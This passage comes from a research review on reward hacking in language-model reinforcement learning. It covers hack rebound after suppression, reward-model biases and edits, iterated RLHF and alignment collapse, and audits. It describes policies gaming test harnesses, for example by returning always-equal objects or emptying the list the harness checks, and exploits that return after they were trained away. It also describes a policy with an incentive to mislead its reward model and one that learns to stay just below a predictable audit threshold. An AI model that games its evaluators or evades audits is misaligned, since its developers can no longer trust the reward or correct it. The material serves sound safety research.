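If the share of hacks had grown at the same rate over the 164 steps before it reached 25 per cent, it would have started at about 7 in a billion. At 256 outputs per step, the policy would sample only about 42,000 outputs in that time, so it would almost certainly never produce a hack to reinforce. A constant growth rate therefore cannot explain both intervals.

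Retained knowledge is not the only possible explanation for this. The policy may have spent part of the first 164 steps without a working exploit. If finding one raised the share of hacks to one in 10,000, growth at 0.108 per step would take another 75 steps to bring the share to 25 per cent, which leaves 89 steps before the discovery. But this delay is probably not the whole explanation. In Beigi and colleagues' sorting example, the policy already submits an always-equal object at step 40. If hacks had grown at the full rate from then on, their share at step 40 would have been about one in two million. At that share, the exploit would have been unlikely to turn up at all, unless it was confined to very few problems.

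Early hacks may also have had a smaller advantage over honest solutions. Honest solutions were improving quickly during the first 100 steps, and early exploits may have passed fewer tests than later ones. Either effect would slow the growth of hacking without any change in what the policy had learned about the evaluator.

Growth can also start slowly because the behaviour is rare. Suppose a policy has only two possible outputs, a hack that earns 1 and a failure that earns 0, with one adjustable score for each. Basic policy-gradient training raises the log-odds of the hack at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the hack's share of outputs. With the same constant in both cases, this rule takes 22 steps to go from 3 to 25 per cent and 164 steps to reach 25 per cent from about 0.4 per cent. The whole difference comes from the starting share, so a rebound 7.5 times as fast is possible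 without any retained capability. The rule is too crude to describe the real run, since it predicts that hacking would go from 25 to 40 per cent in two steps, while the actual policy took about 16. Counting hacks in the first few steps of the original run would show whether a starting share near 0.4 per cent is realistic.

Beigi and colleagues' forecasting data offer a fairer comparison. Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had a high Φ reached a hack rate of 37 per cent in 20 steps. That is at least as fast as the rebound, even though these policies were learning to hack for the first time. Training therefore seems to have taken most of the 164 steps to reach this high-Φ state, and gold reward did not undo it.

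Across 325 runs, *SimHack* found that random variation in training also affected when hacking began. Beigi and colleagues give only one onset time for the re-exposed policy, with no measure of spread, so the factor of 7.5 should not be treated as precise.

### Other behaviours that return

Psychologists have long used the term "savings" for faster relearning after apparent forgetting. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) points out that studies measure savings against different references: the learner's own earlier progress, a different association, or a model that never had the relevant experience. Beigi and colleagues used the policy's own earlier progress. The other two references would distinguish a memory of the exploit from a general change in how quickly the policy learns.

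In one set of experiments in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small chess models on complete games but left replies to check out of the training loss, so the models were never directly trained to escape check. They compared these with models that had learned the skill and then lost it, either because supervision stopped or because they were deliberately made to unlearn it. When both kinds of model started with the same probability of a legal reply, the models without earlier supervision needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill. Past learning can therefore leave a large advantage that isn't visible in the starting rate of a behaviour.

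The same experiments show why a learner's own starting point is a poor baseline. Chess models that had trained for a long time on everything except the supervision acquired the skill with 3.1 to 7.5 per cent of the tokens needed from random initialization, including the steps for restarting the optimizer. Beigi and colleagues' policy had also changed in many ways by the time of re-exposure. A policy trained only on gold reward for the same 260 steps might also start hacking sooner than the original did, simply because it had become a better programmer.

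Marosi and Antal also checked whether the saving was specific to the withheld skill. They invented a rule that relabelled every correct reply according to a fixed permutation. This rule was as easy to learn as the true one from random initialization, but it took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens from the same partly trained checkpoints. A similar test for reward hacking could keep one flaw closed throughout the first stage of training, use gold reward to suppress hacks of the others, and then open either the closed flaw or a familiar one. If both exploits started at similar rates but the familiar one spread much faster, the policy would have retained something specific to the familiar exploit.

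The size of the advantage varies with the task and the method of removal. Among Marosi and Antal's 300-million-parameter web-text models, those without earlier supervision in subject–verb agreement needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as those that had once had the skill. The chess and web-text experiments used next-token training, so their ratios cannot be applied to reinforcement learning.

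Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, matched starting rates in a setting closer to alignment. They fine-tuned models of 2 to 8 billion parameters towards a behaviour, trained them against it until its rate returned to its original level, and then trained them towards it again. The rates matched to within half a percentage point for safety and sentiment, and to within three points for broad misalignment, which they measured on only 44 prompts. For every behaviour they tested, longer training in the first stage led to faster learning in the third. The matched starting rates make this better evidence of a lasting trace than a comparison between 3 per cent and an unknown earlier rate.

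Their analysis also suggests what the trace might be. Let S be the probability that a response to a given prompt shows the behaviour. Let u be the distribution of the first token among responses that show it, and w the distribution among those that do not. If an update changes the network's scores for the possible first tokens by Δz, then to a first approximation

ΔS = S(1 − S) · (u − w) · Δz.

Later tokens contribute similar terms. Two policies with the same S can therefore respond very differently to the same update. Suppose, with invented numbers, that responses are bare programs and two policies each hack 3 per cent of the time. The word `class` opens 80 per cent of the first policy's hacks, 10 per cent of the second's, and 2 per cent of each policy's non-hacking programs. Raising the score of `class` by 1 adds about 2.3 percentage points to the first policy's hack rate and 0.2 points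 to the second's.

This would fit the gold-trained policy if its remaining hacks were more alike, and closer to the forms that had worked, than those of an untrained policy. Beigi and colleagues do not describe the remaining hacks in enough detail to check this. The formula holds for any small update, but Huang and colleagues' experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the link to reinforcement learning is still untested.

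Other measurements also show fast recovery, though with looser comparisons. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) describes fine-tuned models that quickly return towards their pretraining behaviour when further training opposes the fine-tuning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes an unlearning method that reduced a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the targeted material from 78.9 per cent to zero. Relearning then restored it to 78.2 per cent. This near-complete recovery suggests that much of the information had survived, but estimating how much it sped up relearning would also require a similar model that had never seen the material.

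In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that fine-tuning often adds shallow mechanisms that suppress a response only in certain contexts. They made models unlearn material in stages, so that different mechanisms suppressed different parts of it. Retraining the models on one part then restored less of the rest. How a developer suppresses a behaviour can therefore affect how easily it returns, even if none of the methods fully removes it.

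The speed of a reversal can also depend on the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but much of this was due to differences in response length. When the researchers equalized the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of example responses, but a length difference between hacks and honest programs could similarly affect how quickly a reversal happens.

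When a behaviour stops, what changes inside the model may also vary from case to case. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model that became misaligned after training on insecure code. Further training on correct code reduced the activity of the internal features most responsible for the misalignment, but Φ hardly moved under gold reward. The two measures are not equivalent, because a feature can be inactive during ordinary behaviour while the model can still describe that behaviour when asked. Reduced activity also does not guarantee that a behaviour will be slow to return. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a few steps of harmful training brought back misalignment that benign training had reversed.

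Hacking can rebound without a change of reward. Wu and Tang's policies abandoned one exploit and later found another under the same evaluator. So if a policy hacks again after training on the true objective, that is weak evidence that it remembered the exploit, unless the experiment also controls for how easily the policy could rediscover it.

### What longer gold training might change

Eighty steps may have been enough to change the policy's behaviour but not what lay behind it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found such a gap in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several equivalent ways. The researchers deleted half of these rules from the fine-tuning data, then tracked how often a model used the deleted rules and whether it could still interpret them in its input.

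Use of the deleted rules quickly fell from about half to nearly zero, but the models' internal representations of the rules lasted for orders of magnitude more steps before starting to decay. After use had fallen but before this decay began, the models relearned most levels of the deleted rules much faster than new models learned them. Once the representations had decayed, nearly all of this advantage was gone.

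Luo and colleagues attribute the two timescales to different kinds of movement in the weights. A steady push in one direction moves a weight by an amount proportional to ηt, where η is the learning rate and t the number of steps. Random pushes partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only as η√t. The time needed for a given change is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for random ones. When they varied the learning rate, the time to suppress behaviour scaled as 1/η and the time to lose representations scaled as 1/η². A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their original values delayed the loss of representations and, when strong enough, prevented it.

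If gold reward works the same way, the 80-step policy was probably in the intermediate period, when behaviour has changed but the underlying knowledge remains. Much longer training might erode that knowledge through accumulated noise. The erosion might take far longer than in supervised fine-tuning, because GRPO makes no reward-driven update on a problem once every attempt earns the same reward. A penalty that kept the policy close to the checkpoint where it had learned to hack could also help preserve the knowledge.

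Longer gold training could also slow the rebound simply by making hacks rarer. If it reduced the hack rate from 3 to 0.03 per cent, growth at 0.108 per step would need about 65 steps to reach 25 per cent instead of 22, though the policy might retain just as much information about the exploit as before. Luo and colleagues similarly found that relearning began to slow while the representations were still intact, because longer fine-tuning had suppressed the deleted rules more deeply. An experiment with longer gold training would therefore have to track the remaining hack rate, the speed of the rebound and Φ together. Beigi and colleagues tested only one duration of gold training.

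### What random reward removed

Of the treatments in the table, only random reward greatly reduced Φ, which fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps. Beigi and colleagues note that this is about the level of an honest baseline. They interpret the fall to mean that the policy lost a learned capability once the reward no longer had any consistent relation to its outputs.

General damage to the policy could produce the same result, since a policy that had become worse at reading code or writing explanations would score lower on all three components of Φ. The match with the honest baseline is also weak evidence, because Φ may just have happened to be at 0.15 when the measurements stopped.

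The hack rate is another reason to suspect general damage. Random reward did not penalise hacks, yet they fell from about 40 per cent of outputs to between 4 and 7 per cent. A hack still has to run and pass the proxy, so a policy that started writing broken programs would hack less without unlearning any exploit. Coding accuracy for this branch would show whether that happened, but Beigi and colleagues do not report it.

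Random rewards also change the model, because each update moves the weights even though the advantages average zero. GRPO usually clips updates, which limits how far the probability of an output can change at once. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that random rewards with symmetric clipping made outputs less varied in models from several families. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that removing clipping could make training collapse in a stronger model with long responses.

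Random rewards can raise or lower a model's accuracy. In a case that Gupta and Joshi review, they raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about whether clipping, prior exposure to the test problems or the strength of the original model explains the gains. A Qwen coding model could therefore plausibly improve or get worse under random rewards, so the effect would have to be measured.

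Luo and colleagues' explanation suggests that deterioration is likely over time. In their experiments, noise eroded the representations that training no longer maintained, while the data continued to support the rules still in use. Random reward adds noise but supports correct programming no more than it supports hacking, so there is no obvious reason it would erase only knowledge of exploits.

The most useful control would test the random-reward policy on held-out programming problems and ask it to explain ordinary bugs unrelated to the evaluator. If it still did well on both while Φ fell, the loss would be specific to exploits. If all three measures fell, the drop in Φ would mostly reflect general damage.

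Re-exposing this policy to the flawed proxy would also come close to the matched comparison that the original rebound lacks, because it hacked slightly more often than the gold-trained policy but had a far lower Φ. If it returned to hacking much more slowly than the gold-trained policy did, that would suggest that the knowledge measured by Φ speeds up the rebound, while a similar speed would suggest that the remaining hacks are enough to produce it.

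That comparison would still need the accuracy measurements, because a damaged model may be slow to relearn anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) shows this problem in 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity material. When unlearning had changed the targeted material but left general behaviour mostly intact, modest retraining recovered 27 to 30 percentage points of accuracy. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little, which could easily be mistaken for successful removal.

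## Editing and retraining a learned reward model

Patching a test suite can cut an exploit's reward to zero. Flaws in a learned reward model are harder to close, because the model gives every response a score on a continuous scale. It learns this scale from pairs of responses in which a person or a stronger model has marked the better one. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response a beats response b is

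1 / (1 + exp(R(b) − R(a))),

and training adjusts R until these probabilities fit the labels. If the preferred responses tend to have more headings, the reward model can learn to score headings highly, even in responses that don't need them.

Some headings help the reader, so a developer can't just block them all. Editing the reward model changes how much a heading is worth compared with a list, a longer explanation or a correct answer. The policy then adjusts its whole mix of features, including some that the developer didn't mean to change.

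### Prices and rent

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in terms from economics. Each feature has a price under a given reward model, and rent is proxy reward that gold reward does not match. The paper puts proxy reward (R) and gold reward (R*) on a common scale, in standard deviations, and defines a response's rent as R − R*. If training raises the average R by 1 and the average R* by 0.4, 60 per cent of the gain in R is rent.

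They trained policies with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and found that 41 to 66 per cent of the final gain in proxy reward was rent. Gold reward levelled off but hardly fell, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

The type of rent depended on the reward model. Wang, Du and colleagues built one reward model on Qwen and another on Llama, matched so that both agreed with the gold labels on 79.8 per cent of held-out pairs. After training, they asked each policy ordinary factual questions and questions about nonexistent studies, laws and companies.

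| Policy | Reward model | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves ordinary factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before reinforcement learning | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Before reinforcement learning | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen reward model scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, and policies trained against it invented details almost every time. Policies trained against the Llama reward model mostly stopped inventing details, but they also stopped answering ordinary questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The experiment shows that two equally accurate reward models can lead to opposite faults. Each policy trained against only one reward model, so the experiment does not show what happens when a developer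 switches between them partway through training.

By contrast, training barely changed how often policies followed a user's mistaken suggestion. Both reward models scored answers that followed the suggestion about the same as answers that did not, even though the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for those that did. A flaw that the reward model neither rewards nor penalizes can persist without becoming more common, because the policy gains no reward by producing it more often.

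### Biases that persist in current reward models

Developers have known about some of these biases for years and have tried to correct them. In *One Bias After Another*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how well those corrections have worked by examining five open reward models. Four were at or near the top of a public leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa.

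The test for length bias used school mathematics problems. Each of five reward models compared a wrong answer with a concise correct answer, then with a padded version of that correct answer. Padding should not affect how often the correct answer wins, but it did for all five models. The DeBERTa model favoured padded answers. Several newer models penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

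Other biases also remained:

- **Confidence.** All five models scored a confident wrong answer above the same answer with an expression of doubt. Adding doubt to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent.
- **Agreement.** Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the suggested answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases.
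- **Order and style.** Scores depended on where an answer appeared in a list, and correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models.

Fein and colleagues then tried to correct each bias by finding its direction in the reward model's activations and removing it. This worked fairly well for length. When they compared many responses to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. For agreement, they could not reduce support for wrong suggestions without also reducing support for correct ones or causing other damage.

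The same edit can help one model and harm another. Removing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. A weaker version of the edit left the second model's correlation unchanged.

Fein and colleagues suggest that some biases are hard to correct because superficial features correlate with quality and with each other, so editing one feature may redirect the bias instead of removing it. They did not test this by training a policy against the corrected models.

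Some narrower edits appear to avoid the side effects. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses finer-grained style features inside the reward model, which raised accuracy on the hardest part of one benchmark by an average of 7.3 points across six models without reducing overall performance. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts neurons associated with five superficial features and also reports no loss on benchmarks. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a superficial feature to the worse response in a pair and fine-tunes the reward model to keep preferring the better one. So a narrow edit doesn't necessarily damage the reward model's judgement of existing responses. But these benchmarks don't include the new kinds of responses that a policy starts to produce as it trains against the edited model.

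### Forecasting the response to an edit

Developers usually discover how a policy responds to a reward-model edit only after an expensive training run. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the response beforehand.

A feature's effect on the score is the average drop when the feature is deleted from a response and every other character is kept. These effects do not simply add up, so a list of them does not fully describe what the reward model rewards. Deleting headings and bold text lowered the proxy score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49.

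The forecast avoids this problem by using whole responses. Let f be the amount of a feature in a response, such as the number of headings, and let ΔR be the change in the response's score after the edit. The predicted change in the average amount of the feature is

κ · (average over prompts of Cov(f, ΔR)),

where the covariance is taken across the policy's responses to the same prompt, and κ reflects how far training moves the policy. The formula works because training makes responses with above-average rewards more common, along with the features they contain. The calculation needs only samples from the current policy and their scores from the old and new reward models.

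Here is an example with invented numbers. Four responses to a prompt are equally likely. An edit lowers the reward by 0.1 for each heading and raises it by 0.1 for each list item.

| Response | Headings | List items | Words | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 200 | −0.4 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 300 | +0.4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 400 | 0 |

The covariance with the change in reward is −0.4 for headings, +0.4 for list items and +10 for words. With κ = 1, the average number of headings falls from 2 to 1.6, list items rise from 2 to 2.4, and length rises from 250 words to 260. Responses become longer even though the edit did not change the reward for length, because in this sample responses with lists are longer than those with headings.

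### Testing the forecast

To test the formula, Wang, Zhang and colleagues needed to change the reward for particular features by known amounts. They retrained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of responses that were identical except that one had a feature deleted. For most pairs, the label was the original model's own estimate of how likely the intact response was to win. For the features whose reward they wanted to change, they shifted the label up or down. They also trained a placebo copy on the same pairs without any shifts, so differences between a treated copy and the placebo came from the shifted labels and not from the retraining itself.

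They made eight treated copies of the reward model, each with a different combination of changes to how much the model rewarded headings, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They then took six policies already trained for 600 steps against the original reward model and trained each for a 50-step warm-up against the placebo. For each warmed-up policy, they trained one copy against the placebo and one against each treated model, all for 200 steps, for 54 runs in total. They fixed their forecasts before the runs began.

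The researchers excluded two of the eight combinations from the main analysis, under a rule set in advance, because many responses grew long enough to reach the length limit. For the other six, the formula correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes whose forecast had the same sign for every starting policy. It explained 82 per cent of the changes in headings, list markers and length. A forecast that valued each feature separately explained only 50 per cent, mostly because it failed to predict length.

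One of the six edits resembles the worked example. It lowered the reward for headings by 0.87 standard deviations and for closing summaries by 0.46, and raised the reward for list markers by 0.44 and for resource lists by 0.18. Near the end of training, the policies differed from the placebo as follows.

| Feature | Forecast change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Headings and bold text | −0.82 | −1.72 |
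| List markers | +1.92 | +1.95 |
| Length | +1.17 | +1.54 |

The edit reduced the use of headings, but the policies wrote more lists and longer responses. Rent fell by 0.03 in the first 30 steps, so a short trial would have made the edit look like a small improvement. Rent then rose and ended 0.23 above the placebo, while gold reward ended 0.22 lower.

The same reversal appeared when Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked all six edits by their effect on rent. The forecast and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.94 over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by the end of training. The correlation also reversed when they repeated the experiment with GRPO. Rent increased most where the policy had moved furthest from its starting point, and the measured features did not explain the increase. A forecast describes the incentives at the start of training, and those incentives can change as the policy does. In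 a later experiment with a price cut, the incentive to remove formatting doubled during training at one setting and reversed at another.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested replacing the entire reward model. They switched policies from a model trained on 3,000 preference pairs to a Qwen model trained on 20,000 pairs, a Qwen model trained on 80,000, or a Llama model trained on 20,000. Using values of κ from the earlier runs, the formula explained 66 per cent of the changes in headings, list markers and length. It also correctly predicted that rent would fall and gold reward would rise under all three upgrades, and in this case the ranking did not reverse. The weakest result was under the Llama upgrade, where headings increased about 3.5 times as much as predicted.

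This is good evidence that developers can predict some effects of an edit before training. The main limitations are that all the policies came from one small base model and that the researchers followed them for only 200 steps after each edit.

### Training stops short of the predicted optimum

The formula given earlier for the optimum under a KL penalty also predicts the size of the response. Near that optimum, κ equals 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. In the main runs λ was 0.005, so κ should have approached 200. After 200 steps, the fitted values of κ were between 41 and 49.

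The policies might have needed more training. To check, Wang, Zhang and colleagues increased the reward for headings and list markers, trained for 400 steps at three penalty strengths, and fitted the increase in formatting with a curve that levels off.

| λ | Final increase in formatting elements per response | Steps to reach about 63% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 |
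| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 |

At the predicted optimum, cutting λ to a quarter should quadruple the increase in formatting, but the increase less than doubled. Formatting levelled off in each case, so a lack of training time does not explain the difference.

The results fit a model in which something else in training acts like an extra KL penalty of about 0.0065. With it, the predicted ratio between the largest and smallest increases is (0.01 + 0.0065) / (0.0025 + 0.0065), or about 1.8, close to the observed 1.9. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that finite step sizes or clipped updates could have this effect. But in a new test they ran, the extra penalty was about 0.003 after a price rise and absent after a price cut, so it is not a fixed property of the training method. Calculations that assume training reaches the optimum, such as the earlier example with exploits A and B, can therefore get the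 direction of a shift right but overstate its size.

### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

A developer can also collect new labels for the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on them, instead of adjusting chosen features. Christiano and colleagues (2017) found that when the reward predictor was left frozen, an agent playing the Atari game Pong sometimes learned to prolong rallies without scoring.

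In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated retraining over four rounds. They used a policy with 410 million parameters and instructions from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating preference training. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model with 70 million parameters on the labels, and trained a policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps.

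The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy reached a KL divergence of around 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL when each round restarted from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every method. The distributions of proxy and gold scores still diverged as the policy moved further from the responses in the reward model's training data.

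Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the reward model about 4,000 comparisons by the last round instead of 1,000. Wolf and colleagues tested a mixture of data from every round with the total size held constant. It did only slightly better than the latest data alone, which suggests that most of the benefit of pooling came from the amount of data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds, or their scores, did not match pooling with the small proxies but came closer with proxies of 160 million parameters.

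Results also depended on each round's starting policy, and restarting from the original policy was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. With the same method of combining preference data, policies restarted from the original improved each round. Policies that started partway between the original and the latest improved on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

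Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover partly to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. Training can reinforce only what the policy still produces, and a policy that produces mostly one style may rarely write anything better, even if the reward model no longer scores that style highly. Retraining the evaluator and restarting the policy solve different problems, and the best results in these experiments required both.

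### How retraining can sustain its own errors

Retraining also creates a feedback loop, because the reward model shapes the policy and the policy produces the reward model's next training data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the general problem of models that change the data they are meant to predict. A bank's lending model, for example, may lead customers to change their payment patterns, which makes the model less accurate.

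Repeated retraining can settle at a stable point, where the model is the best for the data it produces. A different model might still do better on the data that its own use would produce. Similarly, a reward model might score a dull policy's responses accurately while undervaluing better responses that the policy never produces. More retraining on that policy's outputs would not reveal the error.

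Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first by choosing its outputs, and the reward model responds by fitting them as well as it can. Standard training ignores this response and treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues show that a policy which took the response into account would instead maximise

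R(x, a) + g · I(x, a).

Here I(x, a) describes how the reward model's weights would shift if output a had slightly more influence on its training. The vector g is the direction of weight change that would raise the average score of the policy's outputs. The second term therefore measures how much producing output a now would raise or lower the policy's future rewards.

Standard training leaves out this term, which can cause a failure that Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces those errors, and the policy moves further from the true objective. Even correct labels may not prevent this. In their small simulations, collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true objective. Such a model cannot score every output correctly, so correcting some scores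 can make others less accurate.

The mathematical result relies on strong assumptions. The reward model must reach its best fit after each change in the policy, and its loss must be strongly convex, which guarantees a single best fit. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of a large neural reward model is not strongly convex in general.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the missing term to the policy's reward. If the reward model trains by squared error, the approximation is proportional to

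−(R − R*) · ‖∇R‖²,

where ‖∇R‖² measures how easily retraining could change the output's score. Suppose that a hack has R = 0.9 and R* = 0.1, an honest response has 0.7 on both, and the combined weight on the difference is 0.5. The hack's reward falls to 0.5 while the honest response keeps 0.7, so training now favours the honest response.

The approximation matters because the exact term does not always penalise overrated outputs. It can reward an output that would make the reward model score the policy higher in general. A policy that fully anticipated retraining could therefore have an incentive to mislead the reward model. The approximation removes this incentive by considering only how each output would change its own score.

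The formula still requires R*, which developers do not normally have. Gauthier and colleagues therefore developed a variant that instead uses the change in an output's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest retraining lowered the score, the variant treats the output as probably still overrated.

They tested both versions on a language model with 1 billion parameters. At each of 500 steps, the model generated eight responses to a prompt and was trained on the one with the best adjusted score. A separate model then judged the final policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The version with access to true preferences beat standard training on 440 questions and lost on 256. The version without that access won on 242 and lost on 201, with 374 ties.

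The larger result is not a fair test of foresight, because the first version could use the true preferences when choosing responses and standard training could not. The second comparison is fairer, but the difference was small (p = 0.029). Neither comparison shows that standard training had collapsed in the language model, since a policy can perform worse than an alternative while still improving. The evidence for collapse comes from the theory and the small simulations.

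Gauthier and colleagues' simulation and Wolf and colleagues' experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether retraining helps, but their procedures differ. In Gauthier and colleagues' main simulation, the same policy continues throughout, and the reward model trains on only the 50 most recent samples. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting the policy and keeping all the old data. Whether retraining corrects errors or sustains them may depend largely on these choices.

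### Moving the gap or shrinking it

Wang, Zhang and colleagues provide the closest comparison between narrow edits and broader improvements, because they applied both to the same kind of policy. The policies started with rent of about 0.7. In all six combinations, the narrow price edits left rent higher than the placebo did, by 0.004 to 0.23. Switching to the Qwen model trained on 80,000 pairs lowered rent by 0.38 and raised gold reward by 0.27, compared with continuing under the original model. The Llama upgrade lowered rent by 0.14 and raised gold reward by 0.07.

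Formatting and length increased under all three upgrades. A developer who tracked only those features would have concluded that the better reward models had made reward hacking worse. The amount of a suspicious feature is therefore a poor measure of reward hacking, because a better reward model may reward that feature mainly where it helps.

An important weakness of the comparison is that the researchers chose the edits to test a forecast, not to repair the reward model, and many edits increased the reward for formatting. A carefully chosen edit might do better. The upgrades also added labels for responses from earlier policies, not for the current policy's outputs. The results still agree with those of Wolf and colleagues, whose proxies also improved with more data. Changing the reward for one feature gives the reward model no new information about which responses are good, so the policy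 may move to another overrated feature. New labels can correct several errors at once, including some that the developer has not noticed.

Audits add information about quality without retraining the reward model. Wang, Du and colleagues audited a random share of outputs, replacing the proxy reward with gold reward and deducting a fine for excessive rent. Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. When they increased the share of audited outputs from 2 to 20 per cent and kept the expected fine the same, the policy's win rate with an independent judge rose by about 4 points.

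They also tried auditing only the most suspicious-looking outputs, those that one proxy scored much higher than another did. Slightly more training outputs than expected then fell just below the audit threshold. Ordinary reinforcement could produce this pattern, since outputs below the threshold escape the fine, but it still means that a model can learn to exploit a predictable audit.

Retraining and audits can correct only the errors that their labels reveal. If human labellers prefer confident answers even when those answers are wrong, training on more of their labels will teach the reward model the same preference more accurately.

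## Telling evaluator modelling from re-weighted shortcuts

How much protection a developer gets from closing known exploits also depends on what the policy has learned. If training has only made a few old exploits more common, closing them works until the policy finds a new one by chance. It gives much less protection if the policy can work out what a new evaluator accepts.

There are three main accounts of what a hacking policy has learned. On the re-weighting account, the policy has a fixed stock of exploits, and training changes only how often it uses each one. On the transferable-strategies account, it has learned general tricks, such as tampering with whatever data the tests read, and can apply them to new tasks. On the evaluator-modelling account, it represents what its evaluator accepts and uses this to choose exploits or find new ones.

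Suppose a new harness for the sorting task fixes every old flaw but calculates the expected answer after the program has run, from the same list it gave the program. A program can then delete everything in the list and return it. The harness sorts the emptied list and gets an empty list, which matches the program's output. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which describes a collection of deliberately flawed coding tasks, includes a flaw of this kind.

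A policy with a fixed stock of exploits could find this program only by chance. A policy with general tricks might find it while trying to tamper with the test data. A policy that models its evaluator could derive it from a description of the harness's steps and their order.

| | Re-weighting | Transferable strategies | Evaluator modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next exploit after a patch | An old exploit that still earns reward often | An open exploit that resembles a practised trick | Whatever the policy believes the new evaluator accepts, even if it was rare before |
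| Exploits the policy has never produced | Absent until it samples one by chance | Variants of practised tricks appear, but unrelated exploits do not | Can appear if the policy knows enough about the evaluator |
| Further training after the change | Necessary | Unnecessary where an old trick carries over | Unnecessary if the policy can read or observe what changed |
| Order of internal and behavioural change | No fixed order | General tricks come before their use on a new task | Knowledge of the new gap comes before its use, and removing that knowledge reduces its use |

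These accounts can all be partly true of the same policy. Re-weighting is the default explanation, because every update changes how often the policy produces outputs it can already produce. Evidence for either of the other accounts has to include something re-weighting would not produce.

### What the leave-one-out result can show

Beigi and colleagues' leave-one-out branches do not meet this standard. Hacking concentrated on whichever exploit family stayed open, but the policy may already have been producing all three families at the switch, when about 40 per cent of its outputs were hacks.

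The main results do not break that 40 per cent down by family, but even a family that was rare at first could have become common. When hacking rebounded after gold reward, its log-odds rose by about 0.108 per step. At that rate, a family could reach the observed 49 to 61 per cent in 60 steps from a starting share of only 0.15 to 0.24 per cent, or roughly one output in 400 to 700. The growth rate comes from a different branch, so it may not apply exactly.

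The timing of the probe scores fits evaluator modelling better than re-weighting. The policy got better at explaining the surviving exploit before it started using it more, whereas re-weighting predicts no particular order. But the same weight updates could have changed its explanations and its programs at different speeds, so the timing is not conclusive.

### Errors already present before training

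Zhang (2026) notes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that probe scores can rise during training whether training creates a tendency to hack or selects one the model already had. To tell which happened, researchers need to sample the starting model on the same tasks with the same evaluator.

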